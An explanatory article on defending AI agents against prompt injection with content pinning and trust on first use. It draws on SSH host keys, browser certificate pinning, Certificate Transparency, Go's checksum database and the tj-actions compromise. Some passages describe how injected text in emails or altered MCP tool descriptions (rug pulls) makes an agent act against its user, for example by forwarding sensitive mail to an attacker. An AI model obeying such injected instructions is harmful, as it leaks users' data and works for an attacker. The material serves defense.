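# Content pinning and trust on first use as defenses against prompt injection in AI agents

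## Prompt injection and what a pin checks

Content pinning is a security technique in which a program stores a short fingerprint of something it has accepted, such as a file or a software package, and checks every later copy against that fingerprint. If a copy doesn't match, the program stops and raises an alarm. Package managers routinely use pinning, and the SSH remote-login protocol and the TLS protocol behind secure websites have long used a closely related technique. Developers now also apply pinning to AI agents, because agents read text from many outside sources, and any of it can contain instructions that the user never gave.

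An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending mail or browsing the web. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, notes that the term has no settled definition. Its working description covers anything from a chat assistant that can execute code to several layers of agents that hand tasks to one another.

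### How outside text gets into an agent's context

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The program around it, the client, gathers everything the model should take into account, hands it over as one long input (the context), and carries out whatever tool call the model writes in reply. The result of that call goes back into the context and the loop runs again. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the loop as

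$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

where $f$ is the model, $a_t$ is the action it produces at step $t$, $p$ is the user's prompt, $Tr_{t-1}$ is the record of earlier actions and what came back from them, and $M_t$ is whatever the agent keeps in memory between tasks. Their running example is a cooking assistant. The user asks for a healthy dinner recipe and the ingredients; the agent searches for recipes, checks the pantry and orders what is missing. The user wrote only $p$. A recipe from a stranger's blog would sit in $Tr_{t-1}$ and bear on the next action just as the request does. Nothing in the formula ranks the user above the blog.

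Tool descriptions take the same route. Many agents get them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools that servers offer. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The client asks the server for its tools and receives a list of tool definitions. According to the specification's *Tools* page (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each definition has a name, a description and an input schema, and can also include a display title, icons, an output schema and notes on the tool's behavior. The page's example is a tool named `get_weather`, with the description "Get current weather information for a location" and a single input, a city name or zip code.

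The server's operator decides what goes into those fields and can change it later. The protocol lets the set of tools change over time, and a server that supports the feature should notify clients when that happens. The notice helps clients keep their tool lists current, but it is not much use as a safeguard because it comes from the server that a user would want to check.

Files, emails, web pages and skills (packages of written instructions that an agent loads to do a task) arrive through other channels but also end up in the model's context. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a compromised tool can run malicious code, and that whatever it returns also goes straight into that context.

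### Why the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that makes the agent follow instructions its user or operator did not give. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, hidden text in an email from an unknown sender makes the user's mail agent collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker.

An instruction inside data is weak evidence of prompt injection, because recipes and tool descriptions are also largely made up of instructions. Siu and colleagues therefore count an injection through outside content only when the agent follows instructions from an unauthorized source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. This definition is sensible, but applying it requires knowing where each instruction came from, which the model is bad at determining.

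Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a careless program runs them. Programmers largely solved it with parameterised queries, which separate the command from the values so that the database engine can never execute a value. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this fix does not work for language models. A model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one, and nothing in that process separates data from instructions. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

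The client wraps each piece of text in tags for its role (system, user, tool and so on), and training teaches the model to give some roles more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much those tags matter inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the tags' effect on the activations. They then ran the probe on a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct tags in place, the passages of model reasoning scored 85% on average as "reasoning". They scored 83% with every tag removed, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags, which mislabeled the reasoning.

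So the style of the text outweighed its label. The same measure also predicted real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. A probe needs access to a model's activations, which outsiders have only for open-weight models, so it is less certain how far the result extends to closed ones.

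Prompt injection still worked in 2026, though much more often against some models than others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports some 272,000 attempts against 13 models of the 2025 generation. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, which the organizers treat as an upper bound because attackers saw the conversation in advance. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July. An October benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), ran 41,824 attacks on 19 models, and a substantial fraction succeeded. The best results, for Claude Opus 5, are far better. Anthropic's figures, relayed in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, show no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts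 on a broader test from the security firm Gray Swan. Labs evidently still consider the problem unsolved, since several are co-sponsoring a bug bounty for injections against production agents (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

### Hashes, signatures and the pin procedure

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), hostile text is hard to filter out because the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, and recognizing one is about as hard as recognizing a lie. A pin avoids this difficulty because it checks only whether the text has changed, not whether it is hostile. It is a deterministic check outside the model, which is the kind of safeguard David C favors. However, he puts most weight on limiting what an agent can do, and a pin limits only what text reaches it.

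Pins rely on two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually displayed as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and in practice changing even one byte gives a different one. A digital signature ties data to a key. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. A valid signature is evidence of who vouches for the data, but the data may still be unsafe.

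A pin is a stored hash or key that a program compares with later copies of the same thing. The reference copy is the version the program made the pin from. Under trust on first use, the program accepts whatever the source presents at first contact, when there is no earlier pin to compare it with, and pins it for later comparisons.

For content, the procedure runs like this:

1. Fetch: the client obtains an item $x$ from a source.
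2. Canonicalize: it rewrites $x$ into one standard form $c(x)$, so that trivial differences such as spacing or the order of fields disappear.
3. Hash: it computes $h = H(c(x))$, where $H$ is the hash function.
4. Look up: it searches its own records for a pin for this item from this source.
5. Decide: if the stored pin equals $h$, the client accepts the item and passes it to the model. If the stored pin differs from $h$, the client stops, keeps the item out of the context and alerts someone. If there is no pin, this is first contact, and the client stores $h$, ideally after a person has read the item.

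Canonicalization requires a careful choice of what to include in $x$. An MCP server's response contains the tool definitions and other data, such as how long the client may cache the list. If the client hashes that other data too, it will raise alarms when no tool has changed. If it hashes only the description field, it will miss changes to other text that the model reads, such as "City name or zip code" in the input schema of `get_weather`.

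Tool names are unique only within one server, and the Model Context Protocol specification warns that the names servers give themselves may also collide, so a client needs to index its pins by a more reliable identifier, such as the server's address. The client also has to store the pins itself, because a tool definition has no standard field for a hash of its previous version and the protocol no longer has sessions. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that the July 2026 version dropped them, making each request independent.

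Here is the procedure on the weather tool, with A and B standing for two different hashes. The added sentence is invented and harmless.

| Visit | What the server sends | Stored pin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "Get current weather information for a location" | None | The user approves the tool; the client stores A |
| Second | The same definition with its fields in another order | A | The canonical form still hashes to A; the client accepts |
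| Third | The same description plus "Temperatures are in degrees Celsius." | A | The definition now hashes to B; the client stops |

On the third visit the alarm correctly reports that the definition changed, but it doesn't show whether the change is harmful. This change is an improvement, and a hostile sentence would have produced the same alarm. Any change after pinning, harmless or hostile, is called drift, and somebody has to read it and decide whether to accept it. If that person approves the new wording, the client replaces A with B, and the new definition becomes the reference copy.

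### Pinning a key and pinning content

The weather example pins content, meaning what the server sent. A package manager does the same when it records the hash of an exact release. A program can also pin a key, which fixes the sender's identity but doesn't restrict what the sender can send. An SSH client does this when it stores a server's public key and warns if a different key later appears at the same address.

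The choice between pinning a key and pinning content matters a good deal for agents. If the client had pinned only the weather server's key, the operator could rewrite the tool description without triggering a warning. A content pin triggers a warning for every rewrite, including legitimate ones. A thief who steals the private key can pass as the operator wherever clients check only the key, but altered text still fails a comparison with the old hash. Content pins don't suit material that is supposed to change, such as a daily forecast. A client can usefully pin the key of the server that supplies the forecast and the definition of the tool that fetches it, but hardly the forecast itself.

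### Three ways hostile text arrives

In the simplest case, the source is honest and somebody alters its content on the way to the agent, either on the network or on a mirror that serves copies. Both kinds of pin are commonly used to catch this. The content pin catches it because the bytes differ. The key pin catches tampering on the network if the source signs its content or the key secures the whole connection, because the attacker lacks the private key. It catches tampering on a mirror only if the source signs its content, since a secure connection to the mirror also protects the altered copy.

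A rug pull is a hostile change to a tool or package after the user has approved it. The operator may have planned it from the start, sold the project, or lost control of an account. Content pins are meant to detect such a change, which a key pin can miss because the new text can come from the same server under the same key as the old.

In first-contact poisoning, the source is already hostile when the client takes the reference copy. Neither kind of pin is meant to catch this. The client stores the hash of the hostile text, and the same text matches on every later visit. Similarly, if an attacker alters the text in transit at first contact, the client pins the altered version. The check then fails only when the tampering ends and the client receives the unaltered text.

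## How SSH and TLS pin keys

Programmers use SSH to log in to remote machines and to send code to hosting services such as GitHub. SSH encrypts the traffic, but encryption doesn't help much against a man-in-the-middle attack, in which an attacker poses as the server to the user and as the user to the server, and reads everything that passes between them. To prevent this, the client needs a record of which public key belongs to the server, and SSH clients mostly get that record through trust on first use.

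### The host key and the known_hosts file

Each SSH server has a long-lived pair of keys, called the host key. During connection setup, the server sends the public half and uses the private half to sign data unique to that session. The signature shows the client that the server holds the private key, but not that the server is the machine the user wanted.

On the first connection, the client has no stored key to compare with the server's, so it prints the key's fingerprint and lets the user decide whether to connect. Prefetch Technologies' *Verifying SSH host keys* (2006) reproduces the prompt: a notice that the client can't establish the host's authenticity, a fingerprint of 32 hexadecimal digits, and the question "Are you sure you want to continue connecting (yes/no)?" If the user types yes, the client adds the server's name and public key to a text file called known_hosts, and that line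 becomes the pin. If the user types no, the client disconnects and stores nothing. A session transcript on the Linux news site LWN shows the client repeating the question on the next attempt.

Before typing yes, the user should compare the fingerprint with one from a trustworthy source. Prefetch Technologies recommends logging in at the server's console and printing the fingerprint there. That suits an administrator who can physically reach the server, but a user of someone else's server would have to phone the operator or look for the fingerprint on the operator's website.

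On later connections, the client compares the server's key with the stored one. If they match, it connects without a warning. If they differ, it prints a large warning and refuses to connect until someone removes or replaces the stored key. The client is much stricter about a changed key than about an unknown one, although an attacker could have supplied either.

In both situations the protection depends on the user's judgment. According to *Perspectives*, a 2008 paper by Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig of Carnegie Mellon University, a user who accepts the first key unchecked is exposed to anyone on the network path or the same wireless network, and one who also accepts changed keys unchecked has no protection against man-in-the-middle attacks.

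### Whether people check fingerprints

Hardly anyone seems to verify SSH key fingerprints. The abstract of *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?* (Gutmann, 2011) is the single word "No". Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, had wanted to test whether people would accept a fingerprint that merely resembled the right one, since a published tool could already produce such keys. He approached two large organizations with several thousand computer-literate users. To get a base rate, he asked the support staff how many people had called or emailed to verify a server's key when it had changed in the past several years. The staff could not remember or find a record of a single case. Gutmann never ran the experiment because he saw little point in testing similar fingerprints if nobody queried completely different ones.

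The evidence is weak because it relies on what support staff remembered and filed, which would miss a user who asked a colleague instead. Still, zero cases among several thousand people over several years makes a habit of checking unlikely. Gutmann asked about changed keys, which trigger a prominent warning, and people are presumably no more careful with the milder question at first contact. He mentions another published tool that exploited this difference by making a familiar server look new, so that the victim saw the milder question instead of the warning.

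Some experts don't compare fingerprints either. In a 2015 thread on a cryptography mailing list, someone asked whether people verify them, and the Linux kernel developer Theodore Ts'o replied that he didn't (Ts'o, 2015, *Why aren’t we using SSH for everything?*). He had set up host certificates instead, which make the comparison unnecessary.

### GitHub's key change in March 2023

At about 05:00 UTC on March 24, 2023, GitHub replaced an RSA host key that many users' clients had pinned. GitHub's *We updated our RSA SSH host key* (2023) explains that the private key had briefly appeared in a public repository, apparently by accident, and that the company had no reason to believe anyone had abused it. Users whose clients relied on GitHub's two other host keys saw no warning. The rest saw a warning that includes the lines "IT IS POSSIBLE THAT SOMEONE IS DOING SOMETHING NASTY!" and "It is also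 possible that a host key has just been changed." Some may have seen it before GitHub explained the change, because the new key was briefly live from around 02:30 during preparations.

When Dave Mitchell saw that GitHub's key had changed, he wrote to the Perl developers' mailing list. He said he could "fix" the problem by deleting the line from known_hosts, but asked whether GitHub had really changed its key or this was a genuine attack. Mottram (2023), in *github changed ssh key?*, replied with a link to GitHub's post. At least one person did check, then, but it helped that many people saw the same warning that day and the explanation was easy to find, which would not be true of a small company's server.

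Automated jobs did not have that option. In *GitHub's new rsa ssh host-key* (2023), a mailing-list thread started by Andrew Johnson of Argonne National Laboratory, one participant reported more than 100 emails about failed jobs from a single automated build system. Wikimedia's *Github has changed their ssh RSA host key on 2023-03-23* lists the copying of its code to GitHub among the failures. A person had to make the fix, a one-line change to the stored key.

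GitHub told users to delete the old entry and then either paste the new key from its website or run a script that fetched it from GitHub's web service. Both methods use an encrypted web connection, so users were in effect relying on the TLS certificate system to authenticate the new SSH key. A user who only deleted the old entry and typed "yes" at the next prompt was again trusting a key on first use without verifying it, on a day when an attacker could assume users were expecting a new key.

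Leaving the old line in known_hosts was risky too, because entries there don't expire. As long as the line stayed in the file, anyone who had copied the leaked private key and could intercept a user's traffic could have impersonated the server without triggering a warning, because the key still matched the old pin.

The change also affected people who pinned content. GitHub offers a component that automated workflows use to fetch code, and it updated this component for the new key. Workflows that followed the component's version labels got the update automatically, but owners who had pinned one exact copy and used the SSH option had to update their workflows by hand.

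### Better evidence at first contact

RFC 4255, a 2006 standard, is one of several attempts to give the client something to compare a new key with. It lets a domain's administrator publish SSH fingerprints in DNS, the internet's directory of names, where a client can look them up before it accepts a key. Wendlandt and colleagues object that an attacker who can forge DNS replies can also forge the fingerprint. The scheme therefore needs the signed version of DNS, which was still little used by 2008. The scheme also makes the DNS administrator responsible for checking that whoever submits a key runs the machine in question.

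Host certificates suit an organization with many servers. The administrator creates one signing key and uses it to sign every server's host key. Clients store the public half of the signing key and accept any server whose certificate they can verify with it. Ts'o's example certificate is valid for 52 weeks. Each client still needs an authentic copy of the public key, but only once per organization. A server can later change its host key without raising an alarm, as long as it has a new certificate.

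Perspectives, the system that Wendlandt and colleagues built, needs no help from the server's owner. It relies on notaries, machines in different parts of the network that periodically connect to servers as an ordinary client would and record which key each server presented and between which dates. When a client receives a key that it hasn't pinned, or one that conflicts with its pin, it queries several notaries. An attacker on a café's wireless network can give customers a false key but can't give it to notaries in other cities. The notaries sign their answers, so the attacker can't forge them. If the attacker blocks the answers, the client won't have enough agreement to accept any key.

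Two thresholds define how much agreement is enough. If a client queries $n$ notaries, a key has quorum at time $t$ when at least $q$ of them report it as the server's key at that time. It has a quorum duration of $d$ when it had quorum at every moment $t'$ with

$$t - d \le t' \le t.$$

One example policy in the paper sets $q$ at three-quarters of the notaries and $d$ at one day. In the invented cases below, a client queries eight notaries, so $q = 6$, and accepts only keys that pass this test.

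| Situation | Notaries that see the offered key | For how long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-established server, no attack | 8 of 8 | 2 years | Accept |
| Attacker on the user's own wireless network | 0 of 8 | – | Reject |
| Honest server that changed its key this morning | 8 of 8 | 3 hours | Reject until tomorrow |
| Attack close to the server, begun this morning | 8 of 8 | 3 hours | Reject |
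| Attack close to the server, begun three days ago | 8 of 8 | 3 days | Accept |

For the first day, an honest key change looks the same as an attack close to the server. GitHub's users would have faced this problem on the morning of March 24, because all the notaries would have seen the new key, but only for a few hours. A larger $d$ catches longer attacks but also makes users wait longer to use new servers.

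To guard against dishonest notaries, the design has other machines keep copies of each notary's past observations. A client can compare a notary's answer with those copies, so an attacker who takes over one notary can't invent a long history for a new key. The team left this safeguard out of the version it deployed, partly because a single trusted group ran all the notaries. Otherwise the system seems to have been practical. One notary could monitor several million servers a day. The researchers used their own clients for nearly a year and found them most useful when they logged in to a new server over public wireless or when a known server had changed its key.

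Notaries can't help if the server itself has been hostile all along. They would all report the same key, going back years.

### Certificates and the pins inside Chrome

Websites can't expect their visitors to compare fingerprints, so TLS relies on certificates. A certificate authority (CA) checks that an applicant controls a domain and then signs a statement that ties the domain to a public key. Usually the CA's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs the website's key. Browsers come with a list of trusted CAs, so they can check a site on the first visit. But any CA on the list can sign for any domain, so a break-in at one CA can endanger every site on the web.

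In 2011 Google began to reduce this risk for its own sites by building a short list of accepted keys into Chrome. Chrome engineer Adam Langley announced in *Public key pinning* (ImperialViolet, 2011) that Chrome 13 would accept a certificate for most Google sites only if its chain contained a key from that list. The list then included keys of Verisign, GeoTrust, Equifax and Google's own authority. A certificate from any other CA would cause a fatal error.

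Langley also explains that Chrome hashes a certificate's public key together with the key's type and parameters. He considers it wrong to hash the whole certificate, because CAs often reissue a certificate with the same key and a different expiry date. A browser may use either copy, so a pin on one would fail on the other. The type and parameters are included because an attacker could otherwise get the client to interpret the same bits as a different kind of key. Deciding which parts of a tool definition to hash involves the same trade-off between pins that fail on harmless changes and pins that miss harmful ones.

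Chrome deliberately made one exception to the pins by letting root certificates that someone had installed on the computer override them. Company proxies, some antivirus products and debugging tools use such certificates to inspect encrypted traffic, and the exception was meant to keep them working.

### How a pin exposed the DigiNotar forgery

An intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, on June 17, 2011, and issued the first forged certificate on July 10, according to *Black Tulip*, the security firm Fox-IT's final report to the Dutch government (Hoogstraaten, Prins et al., 2012). DigiNotar discovered the forgeries on July 19 and revoked the ones it could find. By the end of the month it believed it had contained the problem, but it had missed a certificate valid for all of Google's subdomains.

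For weeks, someone used that certificate to intercept traffic to Google. Many browsers check with the CA whether a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar's logs of these checks contained 298,140 different IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Fox-IT treats the number as a very rough estimate of how many people the attack affected. Most browsers accepted the certificate because it came from a CA on their list.

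Chrome compared the certificate's chain with its built-in pins, found no match and blocked the page. On August 28 a Gmail user posted the warning on a Google support forum, and others soon reported it too. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. Fox-IT eventually identified 531 forged certificates. Most browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and a court declared it bankrupt on September 20.

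In *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail* (2011), Chris Palmer, who later co-wrote a standard for pins, credits pinning with uncovering the DigiNotar affair. He adds that Chrome gave users no way to click through the warning. The pin directly protected only Chrome users. Everyone else benefited because a Chrome user asked about the warning in public.

A reader who commented on Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) used a Firefox extension that warns when a site's certificate changes. For some weeks it had produced many warnings about Google's sites. The reader suspected that they only reflected which of Google's many servers had responded, and that may well have been right. The extension compared each certificate with the one the user had seen before, so ordinary variation at Google was enough to trigger a warning. Chrome checked certificates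 against information from Google, which knew which CAs it used, so a warning from Chrome was much stronger evidence of an attack.

### HTTP Public Key Pinning

A list inside the browser can't cover the whole web. Evans, Palmer and Sleevi (2015), in *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP*, the standard also known as RFC 7469, allowed any website to set pins of its own. The site sends a header along with its pages, such as this one, with the hashes shortened:

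```
Public-Key-Pins: max-age=2592000;
    pin-sha256="E9CZ...";
    pin-sha256="LPJN..."
```

The first value is the lifetime of the pins in seconds, here 30 days, and the browser restarts the count each time it receives the header. The other two are SHA-256 hashes of public keys. A site could extend its pins to subdomains or give an address for failure reports. It could also send a report-only version of the header to test pins without blocking anyone.

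Let $F$ be the set of fingerprints of the keys in the site's certificate chain and $P$ the set of pins in the header. The browser stores the pins only if

$$F \cap P \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P \setminus F \neq \emptyset.$$

The first condition means that the current certificate satisfies the pins. The second requires a backup pin for a key outside the current chain. The site's operator keeps the backup's private key offline and can switch to it after losing the main one. On later visits the browser checks only whether the chain contains at least one pinned key, and ends the connection if it doesn't.

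Operators had to decide which key in the chain to pin. Pinning the site's own key gives the tightest protection, but losing that key locks visitors out unless the backup key is ready. Pinning a CA's key makes it easier to replace the site's certificate, but browsers then accept any certificate that this CA issues for the domain, including one it issues by mistake. Operators also had to decide how long pins should last. Long-lived pins protect people who visit rarely, but they also prolong the effects of any error. Evans and colleagues suggest a maximum of around 60 days.

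This is also trust on first use, but it is stronger than SSH's version because an attacker at the first visit needs a certificate that the browser accepts. An attacker who has one can also send a pinning header that ties the browser to the attacker's keys. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that only keys shared in advance could fully prevent this, so they also allow browsers to include lists of pins, as Chrome already did.

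### Why browsers dropped the header

Palmer had foreseen the main problem in his 2011 message, warning that careless operators could "brick" their own sites, for instance by pinning a certificate for a year and losing control of it after six months. The site can't then repair the damage itself, because the bad pin stays in visitors' browsers until it expires.

In October 2017, Palmer proposed removing HTTP public key pinning from Chrome. *Intent To Deprecate And Remove* (Palmer, 2017) argues that site operators had no dependable way to choose their pins. Browsers and operating systems trust different sets of CAs, and CAs change their chains without consulting the sites, so a visitor's computer may use a different chain from the one the operator tested. Palmer also worried about hostile pinning, in which someone who obtains a valid certificate for a site, even briefly, sends visitors pins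 for the wrong keys. Those visitors could not reach the real site until the pins expired. This could happen even to sites that had never used pinning, although Palmer knew of no case, confirmed or rumored.

Removing the header would affect few sites. Palmer cites an August 2016 count by Scott Helme, a web security researcher, who found it on 375 of the million most popular sites. In *The death knell for HPKP*, Helme thought Chrome's announcement would probably end HPKP.

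Some developers objected to the removal. One wrote that a couple of years was far too short a trial and that such a feature might need 10 or 15 to catch on. Phillip Hallam-Baker also regretted the removal, but the low adoption did not surprise him because, he said, most site operators worry much more about going offline than about losing confidentiality. If he is right, more time would not have helped much, since operators who used the header risked taking their sites offline to prevent a loss of confidentiality that few of them expected.

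Chrome removed the header in version 72, released in January 2019. Google's *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 72* lists low adoption, denial of service and hostile pinning as the reasons. That November, Keeler (2019) announced the same step for Firefox in *intent to unship* and called the header too dangerous to use.

Firefox and Chrome kept their built-in pins after dropping the header. Firefox's list covered Mozilla's services and those of a few others, including Google, Facebook and the Tor Project. InfoQ (2023) reports that Chrome still had pins for all of Google's sites. It adds that pinning may also suit software updates and package managers when one organization runs both the client and the server. Such an organization knows when its keys will change and can send out new pins first. Google's engineers recommend that clients ignore pins they haven't updated recently, so that outdated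 pins don't lock users out. Users who rarely update therefore lose the protection.

### Certificate Transparency

Palmer wanted sites to rely on Certificate Transparency instead. It makes forged certificates public, but doesn't let each browser recognize them. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes the system, which the DigiNotar break-in helped to motivate. Several independent organizations run public logs of certificates, and many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with signed proof that at least two logs have recorded it. Domain owners can watch the logs and report any certificate they didn't request.

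Transparency logs are public records to which operators can only add. Each log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, hashing every entry and then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single top hash remains. If the operator later alters or removes an entry, the log no longer matches the earlier top hash, and any outsider who pinned the log by saving that hash can prove the change. The Go programming language's checksum database uses a similar log for software packages.

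Developers who replied to Palmer's 2017 proposal pointed out that a pin blocks a forged certificate at once, whereas with a log, the certificate is blocked only after the owner notices the entry, the CA revokes the certificate and browsers learn of the revocation. One of them added that nobody was going to audit the logs for a small site.

Between February 2024 and August 2025, a CA called Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service. Cloudflare is a large company that sells web security, runs a certificate log and warns customers about unexpected certificates, but it missed the log entries for these. It learned of them only in September 2025, from outsiders, and misfiled two direct reports before a message on a public mailing list got its attention. Fina described the certificates as internal tests, and Cloudflare found no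 evidence that anyone had misused them.

Cloudflare blames its own monitoring, which didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. The company also has too many legitimate certificates for its staff to review by hand, and it hadn't turned on alerts for all its domains because they were so noisy. It was lucky that the certificates were in the logs at all, since most DNS clients, unlike browsers, don't require that.

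Still, the logs let strangers find what the owner had missed. In *Incident Report* (2025), a mailing-list thread about the case, Andrew Ayer relayed Christopher Kunz's further discovery of an apparently unauthorized certificate for the address 2.2.2.2.

Browser makers still support public logging. Google (2026) is working with partners on certificates that replace the usual chain of signatures with compact Merkle tree data, mainly because quantum-resistant signatures are large. According to SecurityBrief UK's *Google tests Merkle Tree Certificates for quantum web* (2026), the new format is meant to keep certificate issuance public.

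### When key pins work

SSH pins work best for someone who manages a handful of servers whose keys stay the same for years. Warnings are then rare enough to take seriously, and the user can usually ask someone about them. Chrome's built-in pins also cover few keys. Google provides the reference keys and controls the changes, so Chrome doesn't have to trust the key it receives on the first visit. HTTP Public Key Pinning lacked these advantages because browsers learned the pins from the sites, other companies could rearrange the keys, and nobody could recall a mistaken pin.

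An agent that connects to a few MCP servers, each with a stable key, resembles the SSH administrator. Trust on first use works much less well for an agent that browses the web. Wendlandt and colleagues warned in 2008 that it suits the web badly because people visit so many sites, and each new site is an unprotected first contact. Browsing agents can rely on the certificate system for these first contacts, as browsers do. When a key changes, an unattended agent also has no one there to find out why, which is the problem that stopped many automated jobs in March 2023.

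Even a perfectly managed key pin only identifies the server. Anyone with an account can host files on GitHub, so an agent can download a skill from GitHub over a verified connection and still receive malicious instructions.

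## How package managers pin dependencies

Most programs contain a lot of code that their developers didn't write. Developers get this code in units called packages, through a tool called a package manager. A package that a project needs is a dependency, and most dependencies have dependencies of their own. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) examines popular GitHub projects that use npm, the main package manager for JavaScript. The median project had 11 direct dependencies and another 150 indirect ones. Package managers check the code itself as well as the connection to the server, because a verified connection is not enough to make all this code trustworthy.

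### Names, versions, tags and hashes

A project can refer to a dependency in several ways, which differ in how much may change without anyone editing the project.

| Reference | Example | What the project may receive |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `semver` | Any release, usually the newest |
| Version range | `^8.3.5` | Any release from 8.3.5 up to, but not including, 9.0.0 |
| Exact version | `7.5.4` | One release, as long as nobody can replace its files |
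| Tag | `v44` | Whatever code the tag points to at that moment |
| Hash | The fingerprint of one copy | That copy or an error |

Most projects store their code in Git, which identifies each saved state of the code, called a commit, by a hash. A Git tag is a readable name for a commit, and anyone with enough access to the repository can move it to a different commit.

When a developer adds a package, npm writes a version range by default. The project then receives compatible bug fixes automatically, but it would receive a malicious release the same way. He et al. call such a dependency "floating" and one with an exact version "pinned". This use of "pinned" is common, but pinning a version is weaker than storing a hash, because a version number can't be used to detect whether the package's files have changed.

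### An install from a lockfile

A lockfile records the exact version, and usually the hash, of every dependency, including indirect ones. The Go programming language records the required versions in go.mod and the hashes in go.sum. According to The Go Blog, these are SHA-256 hashes of each dependency as it was when first downloaded.

Cox and Valsorda (2019), in *Proposal*, use a small module called `rsc.io/quote` as their example. With go.sum in place, an install of its version 1.5.2 works like this:

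1. The go command reads in go.mod that the project needs version 1.5.2.
2. It asks the server at rsc.io where the code is, and the reply points to a repository on GitHub.
3. It downloads the repository and extracts the files tagged v1.5.2. (By default, newer versions of Go download from a mirror run by the Go team instead.)
4. It hashes the files and looks in go.sum for the line with this module and version.
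5. If the hashes match, the build continues. If they differ, the command stops with an error. If go.sum has no such line, this is first contact.

The comparison in the last step happens on the developer's computer, after the download and before the build. The developer therefore doesn't have to trust rsc.io, GitHub or the mirror to send the right files. Any of them can still withhold a file, but substituting a different one causes an error.

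### How Go shares the first download

Originally, the go command accepted whatever it received when it first downloaded a module version, and it recorded the hash in go.sum. Cox and Valsorda compare this to SSH but consider it a bigger problem for Go, because developers download new module versions far more often than they connect to unknown servers.

The Go checksum database is in effect one go.sum file for all public modules. When someone first requests a version that the database doesn't have, the database server downloads it and records the hash. Everyone who later adds that version to a project checks their download against the recorded hash. This is still trust on first use, but the first use happens once for all developers. After the database records a version, neither an attacker who intercepts one developer's connection nor the module's author can change that version's code undetected.

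The database would then be an attractive target. Cox and Valsorda considered letting three or five organizations run separate servers and accepting a hash if a majority agreed, much as Perspectives did with its notaries for SSH keys. They decided against it because it would cost more and an attacker who took over a majority could still give false hashes to chosen users without leaving a trace. Instead, they made the database a transparency log, like the ones for website certificates. With each answer, the server sends a signed top hash of its log. The go command checks that the answer is in the log and that the log still contains everything it did last time.

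A dishonest server could still keep two logs, a correct one for the public and a false one for a single victim. From then on, it would have to show the victim only the false log and never show that log to anyone else. If the victim ever receives a top hash from the public log, the two histories conflict and the go command stops the build. The conflicting signatures prove that the server signed both versions. Companies can relay the database's responses through their own servers, which makes it harder for a dishonest server to tell which user sent a request. If the database doesn't respond, the download fails, because otherwise an attacker could bypass the check by blocking the connection.

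These checks guarantee only that everyone gets the same code. Cox and Valsorda define a "correct" download this way and leave developers to decide whether the code is any good. If the first copy was malicious, the database will still confirm its hash to everyone.

Preserving old versions also makes malicious ones harder to withdraw. In *Beyond Takedown*, Bae and Yagemann (2026) traced a campaign in which attackers copied legitimate Go modules, added hidden code that downloads and runs other programs, and published the copies under new owners' names. The researchers found 2,289 malicious versions. At least 99.4% of those that had disappeared from GitHub could still be downloaded from the Go mirror, which keeps copies so that old projects continue to build. The Go team dealt with 1,377 versions after the researchers reported them.

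An MCP client that pins tool definitions on its own has roughly the same protection Go had before its checksum database. It can detect whether a definition has changed since the client first fetched it, but not whether the server sends other users the same definition.

### The tj-actions compromise

An attack in March 2025 showed why it matters whether a project refers to code by a tag or by a hash. GitHub Actions runs automated jobs, called workflows, to test and build software. Workflows often use components written by other people. One popular component, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that a proposed change affects.

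The attacker had obtained an access token belonging to a bot that helped maintain the component. On March 14 at 16:57 UTC, all 361 of the component's version tags were changed to point to a single malicious commit, according to *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (Esler, 2025). Workflows set to use an older version received the new code at their next run. The code printed passwords and access keys in the workflow's log, which anyone could read if the project was public. Sharma (2025) writes in *Harden-Runner detection* that more than 23,000 repositories used the component, although he found no evidence that the code sent the secrets to a remote server. GitHub took the component down about 21 hours after the tags were changed and restored a clean version later that day.

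A compromise of another component, reviewdog/action-setup, may have made this attack possible, according to *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

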